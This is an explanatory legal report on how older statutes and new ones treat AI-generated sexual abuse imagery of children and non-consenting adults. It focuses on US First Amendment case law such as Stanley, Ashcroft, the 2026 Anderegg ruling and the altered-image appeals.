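# Old statutes and new ones against AI-generated sexual abuse imagery

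## How AI-made abuse images test older laws

AI-generated sexual abuse imagery is sexual imagery of children, or of adults who never agreed to it, that someone has made or changed with artificial intelligence. It ranges from photorealistic pictures of children who do not exist to holiday photos that software has turned into nudes. When image generators (programs that produce pictures, often from a typed description) became cheap and good, most countries already had laws on impersonation, private pictures leaked by former partners, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which many statutes still call "child pornography". Courts in North America, Europe, Australia and South Korea have disagreed about whether such laws cover the new images. Legislatures have had to choose between waiting for the courts and writing new laws.

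Much of the argument is about whether the word "photograph" covers a picture made without a camera, and whether a picture can be "of a child" when there was no real child.

### Synthetic and altered images

A fully synthetic image is made by a computer and shows no identifiable real person. An altered image changes a real person's face or body, or places that person in a sexual scene. Courts also call an altered image a "morphed image" or a "deepfake". *Sexually explicit deepfakes and the criminal law in NSW* (Gotsis, 2025), a research paper for the New South Wales Parliament, traces the word "deepfake" to the alias of a Reddit user who posted fake celebrity sex videos in 2017.

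The distinction matters because an altered image has a victim whom a court can name, while a fully synthetic one appears to have none. In practice the two categories overlap, since a generator can produce a recognisable likeness of a real girl without editing any particular photograph of her. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed, discovered 3,440 AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. According to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), such videos often include real and recognisable victims. Offenders also feed old abuse pictures into the software to make new ones of the same children. Some companies have found CSAM in the data on which they train their models, which weakens the claim that a synthetic image involves no real child, though it does not show that any given output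 came from that material.

### Making, possessing, sharing, supplying

Criminal law also distinguishes making an abuse image from possessing it. Recording abuse used to require a camera and a child, so a statute could treat the maker as the gravest offender and the possessor as a lesser one. With an image generator, one person working alone can type a request and both make and possess the image in the same second. If the model runs on the user's own device, there is no platform to notice. NAAG, the National Association of Attorneys General in the United States, makes this point in *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), and adds that the standard detection method compares files with a catalogue of known images, so it may miss a newly made one.

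Statutes differ over how much sharing makes a crime, from showing one friend an image on a phone to publishing it online. Gotsis found that in April 2025 New South Wales had no offence that covered making a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult for one's own gratification. Showing one to somebody in person, or using one to threaten somebody face to face, might also have been lawful if software had generated the image from scratch. Australia's federal offence did not cover these acts because it applies only when the offender uses a carriage service, such as the internet.

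Supplying the tool is a different sort of act again, since the supplier may never see an image at all.

### How much of it there is

Most of the figures on children come from two organisations that count different things. The IWF's newest count is of individual still images. In the first half of 2026, 6,310 AI-generated images met the legal definition of CSAM, against 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). A "report" to the IWF can contain many images. In 2025, 491 reports contained realistic AI material (The Independent, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026), out of 312,030 confirmed reports of every kind (The Star, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026). Children can also report pictures of themselves through Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline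 Childline. In the first half of 2026 it took 420 reports in which the child believed some of the imagery was fake, against 397 in all of 2025. Those fakes include ordinary photo editing, and some of the pictures fell short of the criminal threshold (IWF, *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, 2026). In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes tips from platforms and the public. Its latest annual count, for 2025, is more than 400,000 tips with some link to generative AI, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, which is a much looser measure than the IWF's. Around half of those tips lacked the detail to show how anyone had used AI, more than 145,000 concerned the use of AI on existing CSAM files, and only some 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made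 CSAM. A figure of 1.5 million also circulates for 2025, but 1.1 million of those tips came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that investigators could act on, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

### The harm each older law had in view

CSAM statutes are based mainly on the abuse of the child in front of the camera. According to NAAG, this abuse is why American constitutional law does not protect the material as free speech. Prosecutors have also cited other harms, chiefly that offenders use such pictures to groom children and that the pictures make abuse seem normal. The outcome of a case can depend on which harm the court treats as the real one. If the wrong lies in the production, a fully synthetic image falls outside the law's purpose, but if it lies in how people use the picture afterwards, a convincing fake works about as well as a real one. An altered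 photograph of a real child doesn't fit neatly into either category, because nobody abused her to make it but she has to live with its existence.

Intimate-image offences are newer. Many date from the 2010s, when the typical case was a man who posted pictures that an ex-girlfriend had sent him in confidence, and lawmakers treated the harm as a breach of privacy. A fake breaches privacy only in a loose sense, because it exposes nothing that happened. Some drafters saw the problem early and included altered images, as New South Wales did in 2017, but Gotsis raises doubts about whether "altered" covers newly generated images.

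The third family, impersonation law, protects two groups. Criminal impersonation offences mostly protect the people an impostor deceives, such as a bank or a police officer, and commonly require intent to gain something or cause harm. Civil rights over one's name and likeness protect the person being imitated, often against unpaid commercial use. A sexual deepfake may fit neither kind of law, because its maker can label it as fake, deceive nobody and earn nothing. Still, impersonation law is the only one of the three families based on the taking of a likeness, which is arguably closer to what is wrong with a deepfake than the leaking of a secret is.

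### How courts read a statute older than the technology

Strict construction is the rule that courts settle real doubt about the reach of a criminal statute in favour of the accused. American lawyers call it the rule of lenity. Modern courts tend to apply it last, only if doubt remains after they have considered the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose. Purposive interpretation means reading the words in light of what the legislature was trying to achieve.

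Suppose that a 1985 statute forbids possessing "a photograph of a child engaged in sexual activity", and that police find a photorealistic image a man generated from a typed description. His lawyer will argue that a photograph records light from a scene, and here there was no scene and no child. A purposive reading often favours the prosecution, but the court must first decide what the ban was for. The image falls outside that purpose if the legislature wanted to stop adults from abusing children in front of cameras, but within it if the legislature wanted to cut off the supply of such material. The parliamentary record may contain little on this question, because hardly anyone in 1985 had a view about image generators.

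Fair notice is the principle that people must be able to find out in advance what the law forbids. The statute, as courts have interpreted it, must have given warning, even if the accused never read it. This is partly why a judge may acquit the maker of an image the judge finds repugnant. The same principle stops a legislature from applying a new crime to past conduct, which makes amending a statute slightly risky for prosecutors with pending cases. If parliament adds AI images to the definition, defence counsel will argue that the old definition did not cover them. Drafters sometimes try to prevent this argument by declaring that the new words merely clarify the old ones.

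### Two ways to write the definition

Technology-neutral drafting defines a wrong by its effect or appearance, whatever the device or method. Technology-specific drafting names a technique, such as AI or computer editing. Two invented definitions show the difference. A neutral one might run:

> "Intimate image" means any visual representation, however made, that a reasonable viewer would take to show an identifiable person naked or engaged in sexual activity.

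And a specific one:

An "intimate deepfake" is a photograph or video of an identifiable person that artificial intelligence has altered to make the person appear naked or engaged in sexual activity.

If a man uses ordinary graphics software to paste a colleague's face onto a naked body by hand, Gotsis would call the result a "cheap fake" rather than a deepfake, because no AI is involved. The neutral definition covers the picture if it is convincing, but the specific definition does not. The specific definition probably also misses a likeness that a generator produced from scratch, because the software altered no photograph.

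Techniques also go out of date quickly. Gotsis quotes a January 2022 definition from Australia's online safety regulator, under which a deepfake is an *edited* file and the software uses many pictures of the victim. By 2023, one clear picture of a face was enough, according to an industry survey that Gotsis also cites. A criminal code that had copied the regulator's wording would have been out of date within two years. Gotsis concludes that offences in this field need broad definitions.

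But the neutral definition above is so broad that it would also cover a painter's realistic nude of a head of government. It therefore needs exceptions for consent and probably for satire or art, and lawyers can dispute each one. The specific definition gives clearer notice of what it covers. Scholars disagree about how well neutral statutes achieve their aims.

Neither version covers images of an invented child, because both require an identifiable person, however the image was made. Neither settles whether the crime is making, possessing or sharing the image.

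### Four test situations

Most of the differences between countries show up in how their laws handle four situations.

- **Situation A.** A man uses an image generator to make a realistic sexual image of an invented child, and keeps it at home.
- **Situation B.** Someone takes an ordinary photograph of a real child and alters it into a sexual image.
- **Situation C.** Someone alters a clothed photograph of an adult so that she appears naked, and sends the result to other people.
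- **Situation D.** Someone supplies the tool with which other people do these things.

Situation A involves nobody but the maker. There is no one for intimate-image and impersonation laws to protect, which leaves only CSAM law or some wider ban on indecent material, and that law has to be justified by a harm other than abuse during production. Where the material is kept also matters, because American courts give some constitutional protection to what people keep at home.

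Situation B involves a real child, and the legal difficulty is whether the picture is "of" her when the body belongs to someone else or to nobody. In June 2024, sexually explicit deepfakes of 50 girls at a school in Victoria, Australia, appeared online. NCMEC notes that the makers of such images are often the victim's classmates. CSAM laws were written with adult strangers in mind, so penalties meant for adult abusers can apply to a fifteen-year-old.

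CSAM law does not apply in Situation C, so the case depends on the intimate-image offences. The victim may well have published the original photograph herself, on a work page or a social network, so it was not private until somebody altered it. Nearly all victims are women. The industry survey found that 98% of the 95,820 deepfake videos online in 2023 were sexually explicit and that 99% of the people they depicted were women, though some academics urge caution about such figures.

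Situation D is the hardest to fit into the older families, which all presuppose that the defendant had an image. General rules on complicity usually require that a helper knew of the crime, and a company with a million anonymous users can say it knew of no particular crime. That defence is more convincing from the maker of a general image generator than from the maker of a "nudification tool", whose only function is to make clothed people look naked. In late 2025 a 16-year-old sued the developer of one such app, ClothOff, in a federal court in New Jersey. She alleges that classmates used it on Instagram pictures of her at 14, and that the company deliberately left it open to everyone without safeguards against CSAM.

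Strict laws against making and possessing abuse images can also put well-meaning AI suppliers at legal risk. NAAG points out that American federal law has no exception for research, so an engineer who tests whether a model will refuse to produce CSAM risks committing a crime whenever the model fails the test.

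## United States: images of children who do not exist

On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, addressed Situation A, in which a man generates a realistic sexual image of an invented child and keeps it at home. It held in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) that the First Amendment protects a person who keeps such images in his own home, even if they are obscene. The federal statute clearly covered the pictures, because Congress had written it in 2003 with computer-generated children in mind, but the charge failed on constitutional grounds. The court's reasoning goes back to a 1969 case about three reels of film.

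### Obscenity, child pornography and the home

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and American courts treat pictures as speech, including pictures that nearly everyone finds vile. Obscenity is an exception. Under the test that the Supreme Court set out in *Miller v. California* (1973), material is obscene if it meets all of these conditions:

- an average person, judging by the standards of the community today, would say that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (roughly, a shameful or unhealthy) interest in sex;
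- the work shows sexual conduct, of a kind that the law has specifically defined, in a patently offensive way;
- the work as a whole has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Jurors have a good deal of discretion under the test. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed for the defendant Eddie Seaton, Hall and Carpenter (2026) point out that jurors apply community standards to the first two conditions but not to the question of serious value, and that a court can still hold that something is not obscene even if the jury decided it was.

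In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state has broad power over obscenity but may not punish a person for "mere possession" of obscene material at home. Police had found three reels of obscene film in Stanley's house, and Georgia had convicted him of possessing them. Georgia argued that it was protecting his mind from the films, but the Court rejected that justification. In later cases the Court refused to extend this right to selling obscene material, importing it or carrying it across state lines.

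Child pornography is a separate exception with a different basis. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982) the Supreme Court upheld a state law against using children under sixteen in sexual performances, whether or not the result was obscene. New York's highest court had struck the law down because it might also cover medical and educational works. Nearly all of the Supreme Court's reasons for reversing concerned the child in the pictures. Producing the pictures involves abusing a child, circulating them hurts the child again, and selling them gives producers a motive to abuse more children. The Court also found that such pictures had almost no value.

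*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) involved both lines of cases. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in Osborne's home, and he relied on *Stanley* in his defence. The Court rejected this defence because Ohio was trying to protect the children in the photographs by destroying the market for such images, not to regulate his mind. It added that the images are a lasting record of the abuse and that paedophiles use them to seduce other children. Since then, possessing CSAM that shows real children has been a crime even at home.

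### "Appears to be" a minor

Until 1996, federal law defined child pornography as images made with actual minors. That year, anticipating rapid improvements in computer graphics, Congress passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act. The Act added any visual depiction, expressly including a computer-generated one, that "is, or appears to be, of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct". Under that clause, prosecutors did not have to prove that the child existed. It applied to people who made, distributed or possessed such images. In its findings, Congress stated that a computer-generated picture would carry the same risk of grooming as a photograph.

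The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, challenged the clause before anyone had used it against its members. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government could not defend the clause as an obscenity law because it did not include the *Miller* conditions. A picture could be illegal even if it had serious artistic value and did not offend any community's standards. The government therefore relied on *Ferber*. The Court answered that New York's law targeted how the work was made, and that nobody abuses a child to make "virtual" child pornography, its term for images produced without real children.

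That left the government with four practical arguments, and the Court rejected each of them:

- Abusers could use virtual images to seduce children. The Court replied that the government may not keep from adults what adults may lawfully see merely because a child might get hold of it.
- Virtual images could whet paedophiles' appetites and lead them to commit abuse. The Court saw only a remote connection between the images and any later abuse, and held that a tendency to encourage crime does not justify a ban. The government would need to show "a significantly stronger, more direct connection".
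- A ban would help to eliminate the market for pictures of real abuse. The Court found this implausible. If the two kinds of picture were interchangeable, it reasoned, producers would switch to the virtual kind, since few of them would risk prosecution for abusing a child when a computer image would do.
- Once virtual pictures looked real, prosecutors would struggle to prove that any given picture showed an actual child. The Court replied that the government may not outlaw protected speech to make it easier to punish the unprotected kind.

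Justice Thomas agreed with the result but wrote that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that a child in an image was real, and that the government might then have a compelling interest in regulating some narrow category of lawful speech. Justice O'Connor, who dissented in part, thought computers would soon make such proof impossible. The Court did not rule on a neighbouring clause about altered images of real minors, which the Free Speech Coalition had not challenged.

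### The 2003 Act

Congress tried again in 2003 with the PROTECT Act. Hall and Carpenter quote the Senate committee's report on the bill, which said the committee did not want to challenge the Supreme Court and described a change in the burden of proof. Prosecutors could use pictures that were virtually indistinguishable from pictures of real minors, and a defendant would have an absolute defence if he could show that no actual minor had been used. The committee accepted this because wholly virtual pictures were then so slow and expensive to make that nearly every realistic picture had to show a real child. It expected this to remain true for the foreseeable future, and it did for about twenty years.

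The Act also created section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which relies on obscenity law, an approach Congress had neglected in 1996. Subsection (a) makes it a crime to produce, distribute or receive "a visual depiction of any kind", or to possess one with intent to distribute it, if it shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene. Drawings, cartoons, paintings, sculptures and computer-generated pictures all count. Subsection (b) punishes possession without intent to distribute. Under subsection (c), the prosecution need not prove that the minor exists. Each offence requires some link to interstate commerce. Offenders under subsection (a) face the penalties of the ordinary child pornography statute.

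The statute's wording is highly technology-neutral. It covers depictions of "any kind" and mentions computers only as examples. A court does not have to decide whether the output of an image generator is a photograph or whether it shows a real child.

The part of subsection (a) that doesn't require obscenity looks weaker. It covers images that appear to show a minor in certain specified acts, such as intercourse, and that lack serious value. It uses only one of the three conditions of the *Miller* test and repeats the "appears to be" wording from 1996. Anderegg's prosecutors avoided the problem by charging him under the part that requires obscenity.

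### The charges against Steven Anderegg

In October 2023 Meta reported to NCMEC's CyberTipline that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated CSAM to a minor's account. The user told the minor that he had made the pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers. Investigators traced the account to Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home. Rissman (2025), in *Judge rules possession of AI-generated child porn could be protected*, reported that his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them CSAM, and that the recipient was a 15-year-old boy. These are the government's allegations, which the courts took as true to decide the legal question.

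When the Justice Department announced the arrest in 2024, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". But prosecutors used section 1466A, the obscenity provision, for three counts of producing, distributing and possessing the images, according to *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* in Tech Policy Press. They added a count under a different law for transferring obscene material to a minor. Nobody alleged that the images showed real children, whereas most earlier federal prosecutions over AI-made CSAM had involved altered images of actual children.

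Anderegg asked the trial judge, James Peterson, to dismiss all four counts. In early 2025 Peterson dismissed the possession count and kept the rest. The government appealed before trial, so the Seventh Circuit had only the possession count before it. At the hearing in October 2025, the government conceded that the images did not depict an actual child and that nobody could link them to one. It also conceded that, on this count, it would rely solely on Anderegg having the images in his home.

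### Why the possession count failed

The Seventh Circuit first considered whether *Stanley* applied. The government gave two reasons why it did not. One was the offence's link to interstate commerce, which prosecutors planned to prove by showing that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. They argued that this link made the offence more than mere possession. The court disagreed. As Judge Peterson had observed, Stanley's reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Besides, Congress has no general power to punish crime, and it includes a commerce element in federal offences mainly to bring them within a power it does have.

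The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults. It relied on *United States v. Williams* (2008), in which the Supreme Court wrote that the government may not criminalise the mere possession of obscene material "involving adults". The Seventh Circuit read those words as shorthand for the usual contrast between obscenity and real CSAM, since *Stanley* depended on where the films were kept and not on what they showed. That is a fair reading, but the Supreme Court could one day read the words literally.

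The harder question was whether an obscene image of an invented child should count, for constitutional purposes, as obscenity or as CSAM. None of the earlier cases matched it:

| Case | Real children in the images? | Obscene? | Conduct | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stanley* (1969) | No | Yes | Possession at home | Yes |
| *Ferber* (1982) | Yes | Need not be | Sale | No |
| *Osborne* (1990) | Yes | Need not be | Possession at home | No |
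| *Ashcroft* (2002) | No | Need not be | Making, sharing, possessing | Yes |
| *Anderegg*, possession count | No | Yes | Possession at home | The open question |

Because of the government's concession about real children, *Ferber* and *Osborne* did not directly apply. But in a footnote to *Stanley*, the Supreme Court had left open the possibility that compelling reasons might override the right to keep certain material at home. The reasons the government offered were the four from 2002.

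The court accepted that abusers show obscene images to children to groom them, and that lifelike images may be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games the Supreme Court had in mind in 2002. But the Supreme Court had flatly rejected the grooming argument, and the lower court had to follow that ruling.

The government also argued that AI-made images make sex with children seem normal to viewers. The Supreme Court had left room for this argument if the government could show a stronger and more direct connection between such images and abuse, so the Seventh Circuit checked whether it had. The court found the same assertions about the use of such images for grooming in the government's 2001 and 2025 briefs. The judges then looked at some of the research themselves. In 2021 the United States Sentencing Commission, which sets federal sentencing guidelines, reported that 43.9% of possession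 offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during their offence. In 2012 it had reported that, according to most research, looking at child pornography does not by itself cause people without other risk factors to commit sex offences. The court called the evidence inconclusive, which seems right. The 43.9% figure describes people sentenced under the child pornography laws and shows how often two kinds of conduct occur together. It does not show that one led to the other, let alone that a fully synthetic image would have the same effect.

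The market argument also failed, because the Supreme Court had called it implausible and the Seventh Circuit was bound by that ruling. The Supreme Court's 2002 reasoning looks less secure now. Convincing substitutes have become cheap, but the Court's prediction that producers would switch to them has not come true so far. Pictures of real abuse have not disappeared, and realistic AI material appeared in only a tiny share of the reports that the IWF confirmed in 2025. This does not prove that a ban on synthetic images would reduce real abuse.

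The court was most uneasy about proof. The government said that AI images were becoming so lifelike that it would struggle to prove that any child was real, that possessors of real CSAM might escape punishment, and that investigators would waste time searching for children who do not exist. It asked the court to look past *Ashcroft*, which was 23 years old. The judges admitted to misgivings about applying *Ashcroft* to today's technology but applied it anyway, citing a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court said that dramatic changes in technology do not cause its precedents to lapse.

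This reasoning is vulnerable because the answers from 2002 were about lawful speech. They concerned material "fit for adults" and protected speech that merely resembles the illegal kind, and obscene images are neither. The government noted that section 1466A, unlike the 1996 clause, applies only to obscene material. The best reply comes from *United States v. Reidel* (1971), which the Seventh Circuit quoted earlier in its opinion. There the Supreme Court explained that the right to look at obscene material at home does not depend on whether obscenity is protected speech. On that view, Anderegg's possession was as lawful as any other reading, and the 2002 answers still apply. A higher court could accept that the right exists and still hold that a weaker justification is enough to override it when the images are obscene.

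### What prosecutors can still charge

The judgment dismissed one of the four counts, and Anderegg still faces trial for production, distribution and transfer to a minor. Subsection (b) also remains in force, because the court ruled on it only as applied to possession in Anderegg's home. Someone who carries the same images outside the home on a laptop has no claim to protection under *Stanley*, or at least a much weaker one.

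The production charge matters most, because the user of an image generator is both maker and possessor, and a prosecutor who can prove the making has little need of the possession charge. Oddly, the law allows a man to keep a picture that it punishes him for making. It is uncertain whether this will last. Rissman quotes Anderegg's claim that he had a right "to possess and produce obscene material in his own home". Judge Peterson refused to dismiss the production count, and the Seventh Circuit did not have to consider it. If an appeals court accepted the claim, the gap in the law, now small, would cover most of Situation A. The Supreme Court tends to read *Stanley* narrowly, which suggests that the claim would fail, but none of the Court's cases on the subject involved a man who made something for himself and showed it to nobody.

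Prosecutors can also charge people with receiving obscene images, as they did with Seaton, who was a patrol officer in Little Rock, Arkansas. In December 2019 investigators in North Dakota downloaded CSAM from an internet address that led to his house, and officers searched it. His lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, say the officers found three cartoon images on his computer that appeared to show boys in sexual acts with an adult woman, and about 300 CSAM images among deleted files that he could not have opened without special software. A friend who lived in a truck on the driveway was using the same internet connection, and later pleaded guilty to crimes of his own. In May 2023 a jury convicted Seaton of receiving the obscene cartoons under section 1466A and of possessing the deleted CSAM, and the judge sentenced him to seven years.

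The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Arkansas, Missouri and five other states, upheld the convictions in October 2025. It rejected the argument from *Ashcroft* because the 1996 clause had been unconstitutional for covering images that were not obscene, whereas section 1466A requires obscenity. The court held that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity "regardless of whether the images depict real or fictional children". It also rejected the argument that the minor must be real, because under subsection (c) the minor need not exist.

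The two appeals courts were deciding different questions, though they seem to disagree. Seaton was charged with receiving the images, and the Supreme Court has never recognised a right to receive obscene material over the internet. His petition to the Supreme Court does not cite *Stanley*. Still, the contrast shows that the outcome can depend heavily on whether the charge is receipt or possession. Anyone who downloads an image at home, as Seaton did, then possesses it there. A prosecutor in Wisconsin would therefore do better to charge a man who downloaded synthetic images with receipt. If he made them with an image generator on his own laptop, there may be nothing to receive, and the prosecutor would have to charge production. If the generator is a website, the user gets the finished picture over the internet, so a receipt charge may be possible.

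Hall and Carpenter's petition makes the broader case against section 1466A. They argue that the statute should cover only a real "person", that nobody can assign an age to a cartoon, and that the obscenity test is a poor safeguard because almost any juror will find a sexual picture of a child offensive. If they are right, Congress has used obscenity law to ban again what the Court protected in 2002. The argument has some force for crude drawings. They treat AI images differently, conceding that the government may have an interest in those because nobody can tell them from real ones.

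In a one-page letter of 27 March 2026, Solicitor General D. John Sauer, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, waived the right to respond to Seaton's petition unless the Court requested a response (Sauer's *Waiver*). The Court rarely takes a case without requesting one. No record that it granted review has come to light, but neither has its order on the petition.

A Missouri trial is more typical of ordinary prosecutions. In June 2024 a customer in a Springfield coffee shop reported that another customer, Jeremy Koppenhaver, was trying to make CSAM with AI. Police seized his laptop and found images of real children as well as obscene AI images. He had used an image-generation website to depict female celebrities as minors suffering sexual abuse (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Missouri, *Jury Convicts Springfield Man of Receiving Child Pornography*, 2026).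 On 2 June 2026, after about fifty minutes of deliberation, a jury convicted him of receiving child pornography and of producing obscene representations of child sexual abuse. *Stanley* would have been little use to him because the government charged him with making the AI images and did not rely on his having them at home. The real CSAM on the laptop would also have been enough for a conviction.

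### Who can change the rule

Two of the three judges in *Anderegg* said they wanted guidance from the Supreme Court. Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion, said so in a separate concurrence that Judge Kolar joined. Lee recalled the warnings of Justices Thomas and O'Connor and wrote that, according to some experts, the day they had feared may have arrived. He cited NCMEC's testimony about the strain on investigators, and a warning that offenders can disguise pictures of real abuse as computer-generated.

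Lee also raised a point that the government had not. Researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If the market for AI-made images increases demand for real ones to train on, then possessing the AI images contributes to the exploitation of real children, and the reasoning of *Osborne* becomes relevant again. This looks like the government's best chance of showing the stronger connection that the Supreme Court asked for, but it would need evidence of that increased demand, and the record in *Anderegg* contained none.

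PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026), a statement from a child-protection group, makes a similar complaint about training and urges the Supreme Court to revisit what it calls "dial-up-era jurisprudence". Generators do learn from existing pictures, as PACT says, but in this case the government had conceded that nobody could link the images to an actual child. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues for reconsidering *Ashcroft* because the justices of 2002 could not have imagined AI-made material in such quantities. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law, though his title suggests changing *Stanley* instead. Narrowing *Stanley* would affect only what people keep at home, while overruling *Ashcroft*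 could again put films and novels with invented teenage characters at risk.

Defenders of the precedents argue more simply that *Stanley* stops the state from punishing a person for what he reads or watches alone, and that this principle means little if it covers only material most people can tolerate. Two years before the ruling, Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* made this point about a state bill. The bill covered only images that met the *Miller* test, but the article argued that this did not help, because *Stanley* was itself a case about obscene material. The Seventh Circuit has now said much the same about the federal law. Defenders can add that the ruling limits prosecutors fairly little, given the charges that remain. Pfefferkorn's *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* gives a reason to doubt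 that a different rule would ease the burden on the police much either. Online platforms must report CSAM, and they will probably report real and computer-generated images alike without working out which kind the Constitution protects.

The ruling leaves legislatures with nothing obvious to fix. Section 1466A already covers every kind of picture and does not require a real child, so an amendment naming AI would add nothing. A state ban on possession would face the same obstacle if applied to obscene synthetic images in the home. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) presents the ruling as a potential constitutional test for Texas law, although Texas lies outside the Seventh Circuit and its courts need not follow it. Congress could still help by collecting evidence on grooming, training data or the difficulty of proof, but the courts would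 decide whether that evidence was enough.

Soon after the ruling, the blog post *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) said the case would likely reach the Supreme Court. It is unclear whether the government has asked for review. The ordinary ninety-day deadline for a petition passed on 23 November 2026, but a justice can extend it by up to sixty days, and a request for rehearing in the Seventh Circuit would have restarted the ninety days. The government also has reason not to seek review, because it can still try Anderegg on three counts and a defeat in the Supreme Court would extend the Seventh Circuit's rule from three states to all fifty.

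## Altered photographs of real children, and laws that require a real child

The government lost the possession count against Anderegg after conceding that nobody could link his images to an actual child. American law protects the maker much less when viewers can recognise a real child in the picture. In Situation B, where someone turns an ordinary photograph of a child into a sexual image, federal prosecutors can use a clause of the 1996 Act that *Ashcroft* left in place.

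### The federal clause

Section 2256(8)(C) of the federal criminal code, *Definitions for chapter*, defines child pornography to include any picture "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable child appears to be taking part in sexual conduct. The child must be recognisable as an actual person by face, likeness or another feature, such as a birthmark, but prosecutors need not prove who the child is. The person must have been a minor when the defendant made the picture, or the defendant must have used an image of the person as a minor to make it, so the clause also protects adults whose childhood photographs are misused.

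The definition covers pictures made by "electronic, mechanical, or other means", which includes collages made by hand. The word "created" matters most for AI, because it covers a recognisable likeness that a generator has produced from scratch. Congress wrote the clause in 1996 and has since changed only the punctuation at its end. The picture need not be obscene. In 2003 Congress added an absolute defence for defendants who can show that no actual minor was used, but it does not apply to this clause.

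The clause covers only identifiable minors, so it does not apply if a generator was trained on photographs of real children but its output resembles none of them. It may also not cover images like those in the Missouri case, in which Koppenhaver used AI to depict celebrities as minors. If a celebrity is an adult when the picture is made, the clause applies only if someone used a childhood image of her to make it. A prosecutor might argue that the generator was trained on such images, but that would be hard to prove. The jury convicted Koppenhaver of an obscenity offence, which does not depend on who is in the picture.

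### Four appeals courts and their reasons

The constitutional dispute is about why the First Amendment does not protect CSAM. An altered photograph may be protected speech if the only reason is that making CSAM involves abusing a child, but it probably isn't if the injury to the child's reputation and feelings is also a reason. The Supreme Court said in 2002 that altered images "implicate the interests of real children" and in that sense are closer to the pictures in *Ferber*, but it did not decide whether they are protected. Federal appeals courts have since considered several cases in which a man put a child's face on a sexual picture of adults.

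John Hotaling had done this with photographs of six girls, which he got from a computer he was repairing and from his daughters and their friends. There was no evidence that he had published the results. In *US v. Hotaling* (2011) the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld his conviction for possession because the girls were the only recognisable people in the pictures and risked harm to their reputations. The judges were especially concerned that he had labelled many of the files with the girls' names and a web address, and had formatted them for a website. Their conclusion did not depend on these details, but the details made the case easier than one about a picture that nobody else was meant to see.

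The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, reached the same result in *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a civil case. Dean Boland was a lawyer and technology expert who testified for people accused of possessing CSAM. He altered stock photographs of two small girls to show courts that a viewer could not tell whether such a picture was real. The girls' parents sued, and he had to pay $300,000, the statutory minimum of $150,000 for each child. The court compared the injury to defamation and reasoned that if a fake looks real, as Boland had set out to show, it can do much of the same damage as a real picture. It added that altered images have little expressive value because an artist can use adults or invented children instead. Boland argued that a child who never learns of a picture suffers no harm from it, and the court replied that the same could be said of real CSAM that a collector keeps to himself.

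Neither court dealt with *United States v. Stevens* (2010), in which the Supreme Court refused to create a new exception to free speech for depictions of animal cruelty. The government had compared them with CSAM, but the Supreme Court answered that *Ferber* was a "special case" because the market for the pictures was tied to the abuse of children. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit took this to mean that CSAM is outside the First Amendment because its production involves abuse. Jeffrey Anderson had put his eleven-year-old half-sister's face on a picture of two adults and sent it to her on Facebook. The court declined to treat the picture as unprotected because nobody had abused a minor to make it.

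Anderson still lost. A law that restricts protected speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny: it must serve a compelling interest that no less restrictive measure could serve. The court found that the picture harmed the girl directly, whereas the harms the government had cited in 2002 depended on crimes that somebody might commit later. It also held that only forbidding Anderson to send the picture would have protected her.

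The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, rejected the Eighth Circuit's reading of *Stevens* in *United States v. Mecham* (2020). Clifford Mecham had put the faces of his four granddaughters on sexual pictures and videos of adults. The judges would not infer from one paragraph in a case about animals that the Supreme Court had abandoned its concern for children's reputations. They also pointed out that federal law has long covered lewd pictures of a child's naked body, including some taken with a hidden camera, even if nobody touched the child. If only records of sexual abuse were unprotected, prosecutors would lose many of those cases too. This is the better argument, because the New York law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Ferber* also covered such pictures.

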